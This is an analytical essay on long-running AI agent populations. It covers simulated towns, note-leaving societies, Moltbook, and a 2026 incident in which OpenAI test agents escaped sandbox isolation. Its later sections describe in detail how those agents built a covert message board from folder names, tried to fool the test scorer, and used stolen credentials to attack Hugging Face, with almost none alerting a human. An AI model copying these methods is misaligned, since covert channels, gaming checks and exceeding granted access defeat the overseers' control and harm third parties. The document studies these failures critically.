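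In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) study chains in which one model receives a text, produces a new version and passes it to the next. They look for attractors, forms that texts tend towards from many different starting points. If, for example, each retelling removed a fifth of the remaining distance to an attractor, about 11% of the original distance would be left after ten retellings and 1% after twenty. Stories that began quite differently would then end up resembling each other. The change at each step may be too small to notice, so testing a model once could miss where the chain is heading.

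### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that models' drift from their instructions levels off over a long conversation. In one test, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while a user kept asking for a more casual style. At each of eight turns, the researchers plotted how far each model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The distance varied from turn to turn but didn't keep growing.

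To estimate where the distance settles, they fitted the line

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

where D(t) is the distance at turn t. The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back whenever it has drifted too far.

These results can be explained without such a force. If the distance at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. For the larger Llama model, b was −1.05. This fits the claim that drift doesn't accumulate, but it isn't evidence that anything corrects the drift.

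Reminders of the original goal had a less consistent effect than the paper suggests. They lowered the estimated level for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7. The fit for the smaller model with reminders is doubtful, because its b of −2.44 implies swings that grow by 44% each turn. The results were clearer in simulated customer-service conversations, where reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average distance by 6% to 12% for three models, although in some cases it began to rise again afterwards.

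An eight-turn test is also much shorter than a run of several hours, so it might barely show effects such as the forgetting that OpenAI saw on long runs.

### When two Claudes talk

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations in which two copies of a model had no particular task. According to IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, most of these conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by 30 turns, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer describes this drift as a feedback loop. Such a loop could strengthen a small tendency towards a subject.

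This looks more like a disposition than a convention, since neither copy needs to expect anything of the other. A long conversation seems to reveal and amplify it. According to the system card, quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this. In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. Having a task may make it less likely, but the two kinds of test also differ in other ways.

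Later models converge on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a test in which Anthropic ran 200 such conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, while the leading topic for Opus 4.6 was "performativity". Since the conversations were equally long for every model, the number of turns can't explain why the topics differ. Anthropic could test how earlier turns affect the topic by giving the first 25 turns of a conversation to two fresh copies of a different model and checking whether they stay on the same subject or move to their own.

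## What happens when agent populations run for days or months?

Naming games and conversations between two copies of Claude end after a few dozen turns. Several groups have run populations of agents for much longer, in simulated worlds and on public websites, and have reported laws, crime waves, belief systems and poetry. Such behaviour is good evidence that running time matters if it appears only late in a run and could not have appeared in a short test.

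### Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World to study agents over weeks. Each of its worlds is a town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents move around, talk, write blogs and trade. Every agent has a role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and more than 120 tools. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, agents must go to the town hall to vote.

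An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also steal credits. The prompts and tool descriptions state that theft, violence and arson are crimes, but nothing stops an agent from using the tools to commit them.

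Each agent has three kinds of memory: a searchable log that records events automatically, a diary where it sums up its experiences, and a record of its relationships, including how far it trusts each of the other agents. Blogs, a billboard and a written constitution preserve information for the whole town.

Any agent can propose a law, a punishment, a new tool or even a new resident. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a full town needs six more votes. An administrative agent outside the population then puts approved proposals into effect.

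Four of the worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The table shows the results after 15 days, with successful punches, thefts and arson attacks counted as crimes. The crime totals come from the online summary by Akkil and colleagues, and the other figures come from their paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes on proposals | Articles added to the constitution |
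|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few votes, mostly in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with an approval rate of 98%. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, but the voting rules may explain part of the high rate. A proposal passes automatically once six other agents have backed it, so the remaining three may never get to vote. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation.

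The crime figures are less certain than they look. The paper reports 352 violations in the mixed world, but its breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown lists 28 arson attacks by an agent called Flora, while an appendix lists 56. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general outcome was the same each time, but they publish only one run per world, so readers can't tell how much a figure like 683 would vary between runs.

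The researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds agent systems for businesses, and their online summary ends by calling for "formally verified safety architectures" in future systems. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary testing and training are not enough. A second season of the experiment was under way in July 2026, according to Journal du Net's interview with the company's chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026).

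### What the first week already showed

The worlds diverged early, which fits poorly with the claim that the important dynamics "only emerge over time". In the Claude world, agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. They kept legislating for the rest of the run, but more slowly, at about three proposals a day.

The Grok world turned violent within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, who immediately hit back. Just over an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole from him, and he threatened Flora in return. Five of the ten agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents lasted up to seven days but did too little to keep themselves alive. A one-day test would have revealed the lawmaking and the violence, and probably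 the agents' failure to maintain their energy.

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge the early divergence, writing that the eventual type of outcome was essentially fixed within the first week. They suggest using early data to predict where a population is heading, but haven't yet tested such predictions on new runs. If such predictions work, a week of observation would be enough to recognise each type of society.

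Fifteen days may also overstate how much happened. Akkil and colleagues describe the period as simulated time in one place and as real time in another. The town follows New York's clock and weather, which suggests that simulated and real time were the same. In the Claude world, the agent Kade took 1,826 actions over the run, or about 120 a day. At ten seconds per action, a faster simulation might reproduce much of the run in about five hours, unless the daily news and weather were important.

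### What came later

Some behaviors did appear late, most clearly in the peaceful Claude world. Akkil and colleagues used another model to search all 70,489 logged actions for violations, including lies, and then checked the suspected lies against the town's records. The first lies they detected among the Claude agents came on the tenth day, and by the end of the run they had flagged 29 statements. In 18 of them, an agent that still had credits claimed to have run out and asked others for help. The other 11 came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the population would react.

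A lie told to five agents counts five times, so the 29 flagged statements represent only about six episodes. If each episode were equally likely to fall on any of the 17 dates covered by the daily totals, the chance that all six would fall on the last eight dates would be (8/17)^6, or about 1%. This suggests that lying became more likely over time, and didn't just have more chances to occur. But this was a single run, one episode may have led to another, and the search probably missed some lies.

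The experiments also show how an early decision can shape later behaviour. On the first day, the Claude agents began passing laws on testable claims, which rewarded experiments of this kind. Agents then used deliberate falsehoods as a research method, which nobody seems to have foreseen when proposing the laws. A nine-day test would have missed this, but a much shorter test might have caught it if fresh agents had been given the constitution as it stood on the tenth day.

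Crime in the Gemini world may have become more frequent over time. Akkil and colleagues describe the total number of crimes as rising almost in a straight line, which implies a nearly steady rate, but the model that searched the logs flagged about 36 actions a day in the first week and 77 a day afterwards. Those counts include failed attempts and mentions of past crimes, so the increase may only reflect agents talking more about past crimes as these accumulated.

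In a more constructive example from the mixed world, a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions by the town's agents on the twelfth day. The analysis cited four earlier papers by residents and made four predictions to be checked later. Lovely also built a monument to agents that had died. Neither could have happened on the first day, before any residents had written papers or died. An experimenter could give the papers to a new agent to test whether the agents needed twelve days of experience or only the accumulated material.

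Not everything accumulated. Agents could write new tools for the whole town to use, but they added only two across all five worlds and used them nine times in total. No world gained a new resident either.

Some of the reported behaviour was also close to the agents' instructions. Flora's role description called for proposals on taxes and penalties and for an economy that makes doing nothing expensive, and in the Claude world Flora proposed the tax on inactivity. Lovely's role was to preserve the town's history and create traditions, which makes a monument less surprising. The prompt listed punching as a way to gain influence, while calling it a crime. All five worlds used the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the differences between worlds, but they do make it harder to argue that nobody designed the behaviour.

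### The mixed population

The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. Violations made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed world, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok world. For the Gemini agents, the share was 4.2%, compared with 5.3% in the all-Gemini world.

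Akkil and colleagues call such changes normative drift, in which agents adjust to the norms of those around them. They attribute the Grok agents' improvement to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere say the Claude agents in the same town were exposed to a "high-violation majority". A simpler explanation for Grok is that violence in the town spread through retaliation, so agents surrounded by others that rarely hit back had fewer fights to continue.

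Their main example of a good agent changing for the worse is Kade, which ran on Claude in both worlds. In the mixed world, Flora burned Kade's home and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, while in the all-Claude world Kade committed none in 1,826. At the mixed world's rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, with about a 26% chance of none, so these counts are not enough to conclude that Kade's behaviour changed.

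The episode shows Claude retaliating against a particular attacker, not adopting a general norm. A short test could check whether Claude would have done the same on the first day by giving a new agent a burned house and a known culprit. The long run produced repeated arson, a situation the developers might not have thought to test.

Crime in the mixed world eventually levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. The online summary by Akkil and colleagues dates the plateau to when seven of the ten agents died. Those deaths are enough to explain it, since only three agents were left to commit crimes or suffer them.

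Another claim in the summary is that agent societies reach tipping points at which coordination either emerges fully or collapses, rather than decaying gradually. The experiment gives little support for this. The mixed world lost most of its agents yet had a working economy, and disorder in the Gemini world increased throughout the run while all ten agents survived.

### Smallville and Project Sid

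Earlier simulations were much shorter. In Smallville, a simulated town that Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, each language-model agent had a stream of memories, a way to score their importance, and a routine for reflecting on them. Akkil and colleagues say the simulation ran for one to seven simulated days, although they mention 48-hour windows in their online summary. Smallville's agents formed relationships and held believable conversations.

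Project Sid, the four-hour Minecraft experiment of 2024, used a larger population. Its agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including a religion. These behaviours all appeared within four hours, possibly much sooner, but a general description of the results doesn't show which came first.

Emergence World gave its agents roles at the start, so it can't show how long specialisation takes without instructions. Project Sid suggests that a few hours can be enough, at least when many agents interact quickly.

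### Notes that remain after their authors die

In TerraLingua, a simulation from the technology company Cognizant, each agent dies after at most 100 steps, so a full run of 3,000 steps covers at least 30 successive lifetimes. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food. They can reproduce, talk to others nearby, steal energy, and leave written notes on the grid that later agents can read, edit or destroy. This setup resembles the company in the first section that replaced its agents every 20 minutes but kept the same folder.

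*TerraLingua* (Paolo, Warner and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of this world, with five runs of each. All began with 20 agents running on a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The standard version had scarce food and gave agents minimal guidance. In another, agents could write notes but could not see any after creating them. Runs ended early if the population died out, so their length varied widely.

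| Version | Average length in steps | Notes per agent | Complexity of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.68 |
| Notes can't be read | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.60 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.62 | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 | 0.63 |

The complexity score combines measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and how hard the text is to compress. By this measure, the populations that lasted longest wrote some of the simplest notes, and those that lasted little more than one lifetime wrote the most complex. The agents in these short-lived populations had been instructed to be creative, and they died out because they concentrated on writing and neglected to eat or reproduce. Their high score probably comes more from that instruction than from anything that built up among them.

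When agents couldn't read notes, the population survived longer than in the standard version, but it showed less division of labour and less collective memory, and split into more separate communities. Paolo and colleagues found that norms still appeared, presumably through conversation, but they suspect these didn't last.

The researchers also had a model trace which notes built on earlier ones. Chains were short when agents couldn't read the notes, but that is almost inevitable, since an agent can't build on a note it can't see. A fairer comparison is with the plentiful-food version, where the longest chain in a run averaged 102 notes, compared with 175 in the standard version. Paolo and colleagues take the longer chains as a sign of cumulative culture. But some of the difference may come from having more time to add notes, since the standard populations lasted four times as long and their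 longest chains grew more slowly per step.

Giving each agent a longer memory didn't help. When agents could see their last 20 steps instead of one, populations lasted an average of 755 steps and produced only 2.84 notes per agent. Paolo and colleagues think the extra text overloaded the model. A more capable model might handle the extra text better, so this result may not apply to 2026 agents in general.

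In one standard run, early greetings led to shared project ideas, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a detailed master plan that also drew on notes about food. A short run would have ended before the plan appeared. Another published sequence began late in a run, around step 2,600, when an agent wrote a note ordering all agents to report to a particular cell and threatening those that refused. Others replied with manifestos for freedom, and by step 2,790 an agent had written a new note threatening to destroy unauthorised collaborations.

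Elements of that dispute appeared much earlier. In a note from step 4, an agent claimed an area and warned off trespassers, and in one from step 23, an agent set up a place for sharing energy. These examples come from different runs, and the researchers chose them for illustration, so they don't establish a typical order of events. They suggest that agents could claim authority or offer help almost immediately, but could have long exchanges about who should be in charge only once there were earlier notes to respond to.

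The measurements depend heavily on other models' judgment. Claude models labelled the agents' behaviour, rated how new each note was and decided which notes had influenced that behaviour. Most of what the populations produced over thousands of steps was repetition. The models gave most notes a novelty score of zero, and only 0.21% of notes in the standard version received a high score, compared with 0.12% when agents couldn't read notes.

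### A week in the public TerraLingua

Cognizant opened a continuous version of TerraLingua to the public in July 2026. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) reports that one family of agents turned poetry into a tradition lasting about 28 generations. The family's first agent had a name but no personality instructions. The family wrote nearly 6,000 poems, and within about 1,650 steps it had adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS".

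Another family, which Cognizant followed for 117 generations, developed quotas for reproduction and recorded whether each member had met its "genetic duty". Some of its agents later rejected the system and wrote manifestos against it, and four agents signed an agreement that required consent. This rebellion could only happen once the quotas existed. As with the Claude world's constitution, though, a short test could start with the quotas already in place.

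Cognizant writes that none of the behaviours in its account were designed, but its staff planted the text behind one of them, a mock scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original. Over later generations, agents expanded the six rules into more than 2,550, until a group of 675 agents that called themselves Destroyers removed 98.6% of the material. The remaining material included advice to tell the truth, show one's work and respect consent.

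Staff supplied the subject, but they didn't plan the growth, the destruction or the moral rules that survived. Planted texts don't always have such an effect. When someone added Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat*, a collection of Persian poems, only five agents read it, even though poetry was already popular.

The account presents the most striking stories from one world, which nobody has rerun. Readers can't tell whether another run would produce poets again, or whether the first poet's name had suggested the subject. An agent called bad_troll, which robbed a newborn neighbour and boasted about it, may also have been acting out its name. The company has a product to promote, and it doesn't say how many families developed no notable culture.

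The numbers do show that a long history doesn't require long-lived agents. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) makes the same point about the earlier experiments, where agents found and extended notes written long before they existed. Limiting how long each agent runs would not have stopped this process.

### Agents on the open internet

Field experiments add real websites and real people, which makes causes harder to separate. The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents use their own computers and share a group chat, grew from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight. If the later agents coordinated more, researchers couldn't attribute that to the longer day, because there were also more agents and newer models.

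*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study, gave agents email, chat and lasting memory for two weeks while researchers tried to make them misbehave. A failure on the tenth day of such a study may mean only that nobody had tried that attack before, in which case a short test with the same attack could have found the same failure on the first day.

Moltbook is a far larger discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in forums on particular topics. It opened in January 2026, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. The study describes the interaction as having no human users, but an agent's owner can tell it what to post, and that post may look just like one the agent decided to write.

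Some researchers believe the agents have formed a kind of society. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises a study of more than 150,000 agents, in which researchers found communities around subjects such as philosophy, travel and the agents' own identity. It also describes Manik and Wang's study of 39,026 posts. About 18% of the posts contained language urging others to act, yet toxic replies were rare. Manik and Wang suggest that the agents had developed ways to regulate each other.

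Both findings could have explanations that depend less on the agents' interaction. The site sorts discussion into topics from the start, and language models often write about consciousness and identity when left to choose a subject, as the conversations between two Claudes show. Developers also train models to be polite. If the same models would answer the same posts politely when each worked alone, the lack of toxic replies isn't evidence of a shared norm. A single figure for the whole sample also doesn't show whether replies became more polite as the agents gained experience.

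*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study of Moltbook in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems. Agents may be copying each other's votes, as they copied formats on the wiki. They may also be voting for whatever the site displays most prominently, which would concentrate votes even without copying. Neither process needs months, since a post can collect its votes soon after it appears.

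Cognizant is sceptical of Moltbook for a different reason, arguing that the site still resembles conversation more than a society because ideas come and go and little lasts long enough to affect what agents do later. Cognizant has its own platform to promote, and old posts on Moltbook remain available. But if no agent returns to a post, it affects later behaviour no more than the notes that TerraLingua's agents couldn't read.

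## How did agents that were meant to be isolated begin to communicate in 2026?

OpenAI intended to keep its test agents apart, unlike the agents in these simulations and on these websites, which were free to talk to each other. Yet in July 2026 about 1,200 of the test agents came to share a message board, and about 700 bypassed their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The board preserved the agents' messages, so researchers could trace how a protocol that nobody designed developed, almost from its first message.

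Two accounts cover this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's technical report on the incident goes back to April. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Notes in a shared store

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes but gave them one shared store of software packages, so that they could install programs without using the public internet. The agents could also write to the store, so one agent could leave files for others to read. An agent first wrote a file there on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database file that its task required. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note asking any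 reader to upload it.

Other agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own requests. By 26 May, some were acting on information in the notes. The first two-way exchange that OpenAI could confirm took place on 17 June, 36 days after the first note.

On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages.

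OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, less than a day after the first of the new agents had started, some were exchanging messages again. The wipe had removed the earlier messages but not what a model had learned. According to OpenAI, the research model behind the new board had trained while the old board was open.

That would help explain why communication returned so quickly. But OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents, and many of them had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The new agents therefore had more chances to find a channel, and more reason to look for help, than the agent that needed a protein file in May.

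### A board made of folder names

The agents created two boards on 8 July. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the one that became popular. It had discovered that it could create folders in the store, and it spent hours testing possible uses for them. After seven hours it concluded that its task was impossible. It had already noticed other agents using the same store, and now realised that they could read the folders' names. At about 23:00 it created a folder whose name was a request for help and ideas.

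OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01, seven hours earlier. PHASEONE10841 made its first test folders at roughly that time, so the two accounts are probably based on different starting events.

Three hours after the request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The rate had fallen from about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours to about 255 in the next three, and fewer new agents were joining. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further sets, so much of the later growth came from the increase in agents and not only from the passage of time.

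The agents developed a full protocol for their messages, and its main parts appeared within hours. Most messages began with "zz", followed by a word for the type of message, such as ASK, INFO or OFFER. They usually included the sender's name and often the recipient's. Many gave the time, with "OS2113" standing for 21:13, and ended with the name under which to post an answer.

Labels such as ASK are weak evidence of emergence, since an agent working alone might have used them too. The "zz" is more interesting. Wijk and colleagues believe that agents kept it because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. PHASEONE10841 may have taken it from an unrelated entry that started with the same letters, in which case the convention began by accident.

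The other board allows a rough comparison, since agents in the same tests had started it about five hours earlier and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. The two messages published from it start with an agent's name instead of "zz" and separate words with hyphens instead of the main board's underscores. This suggests that similar agents could have settled on a different format, but two messages are weak evidence, and both start with the same name.

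New agents often understood terse messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents from different developers might need much longer to understand each other.

### The handover

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board and asked for notes. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted its findings and unfinished projects as an encoded file.

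The successor thanked it and began to organise the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July, and that its share fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

The successor started with ten hours of the group's findings, but it also inherited a mistake. The agents had read the paper describing their test and concluded that an automatic judge would examine how they had reached their answers. PHASEONE10841 presented this as fact in its messages to the successor. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat it. An agent that had joined later or worked alone might have avoided the error.

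### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

The protocol kept changing after the first evening. This table gives the approximate time of some developments, counted from the first request for help.

| Time (UTC) | Hours after the first message | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 3 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, morning | About 10 | Agents start sharing files, and PHASEONE10841 hands over its notes |
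| 9 July, 21:13 | 22 | An agent creates a personal mailbox that nobody uses |
| 10 July, about 02:00 | 27 | Another agent invents the mailbox independently |
| 10 July, about 10:00 | 35 | An agent sees a mailbox and copies the idea |
| 13 July, 07:33 | 105 | An agent posts the first key for signing messages |

Agents made most of these changes to solve problems that the board had created. A folder name can hold only a short text, so they cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and wrote scripts to send and reassemble them. By the end of 13 July they had shared 5,161 files this way, which took up almost a million entries.

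All these entries made the board hard to read. By the evening of 9 July, the list of names had grown to 14 megabytes. One agent created a folder as its mailbox and asked another to put a reply in it, but no agent did.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same problem. It considered asking others to post inside a folder of its own, noted that this was "not the existing convention", and decided to introduce it. Wijk and colleagues believe it didn't know about the earlier attempt. Minutes later, it looked for a partner's mailbox, found none and sent an ordinary message instead. The partner first used 23619E's mailbox about five hours after that, and had its own by 11 July.

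The earliest clear case of copying happened the same day. An agent looked into a seven-minute-old mailbox, reasoned that a short list would be easier to read than the full one, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes.

Two agents had the idea within five hours of each other, so it can't have been hard to find, but it became a convention only when others used it. The timing probably depended more on how crowded the list was than on how long the agents had been running. A group twice as large might have filled the list and started looking for a remedy in half the time.

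The agents also needed ways to avoid interfering with each other. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to forbid an action, STOP to end one, and "owner" for the agent in charge of something. HOLD appears in the message that announced the failed mailbox, so it was in use within a day.

In one case, a team had agreed that only agent B would write to a particular shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over. The agents were using earlier behaviour as a precedent, which they could do only because the group had a record of it.

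The rules often failed too. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless vetoed, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work even though it had posted a HOLD.

Activity peaked on 11 July, the day of the main attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended these runs, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget at the time, but they don't know what it was. Traffic fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

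At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Half an hour later, an agent known as CDA added digital signatures to the protocol. An agent signs its messages with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that any reader can use to check the signatures. If two messages have signatures that match the same public key, the same writer sent both, but the signatures don't prove who that writer is.

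Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had posted public keys. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day, including 90 from CDA. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. The scheme would be useless if all agents did this.

Digital signatures, mailboxes and vetoes all appear in the text that models learn from, so only the group's adoption of them was emergent. The signatures are the best evidence in this history that a protocol can grow more complex because time passes, rather than because there are more agents. Agents began using them on the fifth day, about 30 hours after much of the population had gone. But they did so after a single accident, which could have happened on the first day. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and began signing too, based on what the earlier agents had left there.

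About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Of the messages that the investigators could classify, just over half shared information or ideas, about a quarter were questions or requests, and the rest were results, coordination or automatic logs.

### What several days made possible

Wijk and colleagues say the projects on the board became so ambitious partly because of the agents' budgets. Some agents could work for many days, and their transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. A long-running coordinator could assign a task, wait for the result and assign the next one. If each coordinator had stopped after an hour, the group would have needed hourly handovers, like the company that replaces its agents every 20 minutes.

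The investigators also believe that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest cases are experiments that risked ending the run of the agent that carried them out. If such an experiment went wrong, a lone agent would learn nothing from it, however long it could otherwise have run, but agents sharing the board could read the result or at least notice that the volunteer had stopped posting.

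Long-running agents therefore recruited volunteers that had little budget left. One series of experiments, meant to find out how OpenAI scored the tests, lasted two days. Agents near the end of their runs tried the idea on 9 July and dropped it. The successor of PHASEONE10841 read their reports and put other agents in charge. Several attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July, one volunteer obtained a small part of the answer with technical help from half a dozen others. This resembles the model in which ten agents share every discovery.

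These agents spent their last hours on work that could benefit only others, so the prospect of a long future does not easily explain their help. Many believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing the test and so had little to lose by helping. Other agents also pressured them, and one agent with a very large remaining budget gave in after some hesitation. In their reasoning, agents often wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective", and few seem to have tried to benefit from the board without contributing.

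Another project needed time to develop. On 9 July, an agent reported that its working environment had crashed and restarted. Others suggested that the environment had run out of memory, then dropped that explanation when later restarts didn't fit it. One agent coined the name RESETWATCH for reports on the subject. The restarts came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones on the night of 10 to 11 July. After the larger waves, agents built automatic logs to record the exact time of the next restart. More agents would have produced more reports of each wave, but wouldn't have made the next wave come sooner.

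It is unclear how much this achieved. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer and never found one. Wijk and colleagues say the difficulty of the milestones is hard to judge without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal.

OpenAI addresses length more directly, claiming that the longer it allowed a model to work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. The accompanying chart plots the rate of participation against reasoning effort, not hours. OpenAI had allowed its agents different numbers of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model writes while working through a problem, and some could use far more than its products permit. OpenAI writes that participation "could rise" with the number of these tokens, but gives no rates in the text.

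The chart is relevant because tokens are one measure of run length. However, a model set to high effort may also examine its surroundings more thoroughly at each step, rather than just run for longer. Most participants only had to find a board that already existed. They were more likely to find it in a longer search, but this supports only the weak claim that agents discover more in long runs. The rate of joining isn't evidence of whether longer runs made the protocol more elaborate.

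### What the model had learned in training

After the incident, OpenAI looked for unauthorised communication between agents in the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant during training, but more serious cases, such as giving other agents data they weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they may still have been rare at the end of training.

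OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which exchange information through an official channel. Collaboration helps in those tasks, and OpenAI believes the models carried the habit over to tasks where the channel wasn't available. In its account, agents first left notes in shared places as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they weren't alone and wrote back, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

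This account fits what happened in July, when agents discovered the board and immediately began to ask and answer questions and divide up tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model specifically for persistence and collaboration. The company could test the explanation by training a similar model without the collaboration tool and seeing whether serious cases still become more common. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the explanation, because the agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

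If OpenAI is right, the relevant operating time is partly time spent in training. An agent that wrote to the message board in its first hour on 8 July may have been repeating something its model had learned over several weeks of training. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

### Agents that declined

Not every agent joined the attack. One came across it, judged that another agent was acting maliciously, and decided to stay away. Another refused to use a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using other credentials.

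The protocol occasionally restrained the agents. One agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, saying it would probably be unwanted or manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. But the agent that issued the veto had also found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, so it was objecting to one method rather than to the attack.

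Such cases were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

### How reliable is the reconstruction?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries. They could read only a small part themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. They regard this as a serious limitation. One agent missed a large amount of data for some time, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

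GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worry that it made the group look better coordinated and more impressive than it was. They never saw it lie to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The totals, mailboxes and public keys come from stored entries that anyone with access could recount, although the simple text rules used to sort messages by type made some mistakes. The estimate of how many assignments came from one coordinator and the motives attributed to agents that joined the attack depend more on a model's interpretation of long, cryptic text.

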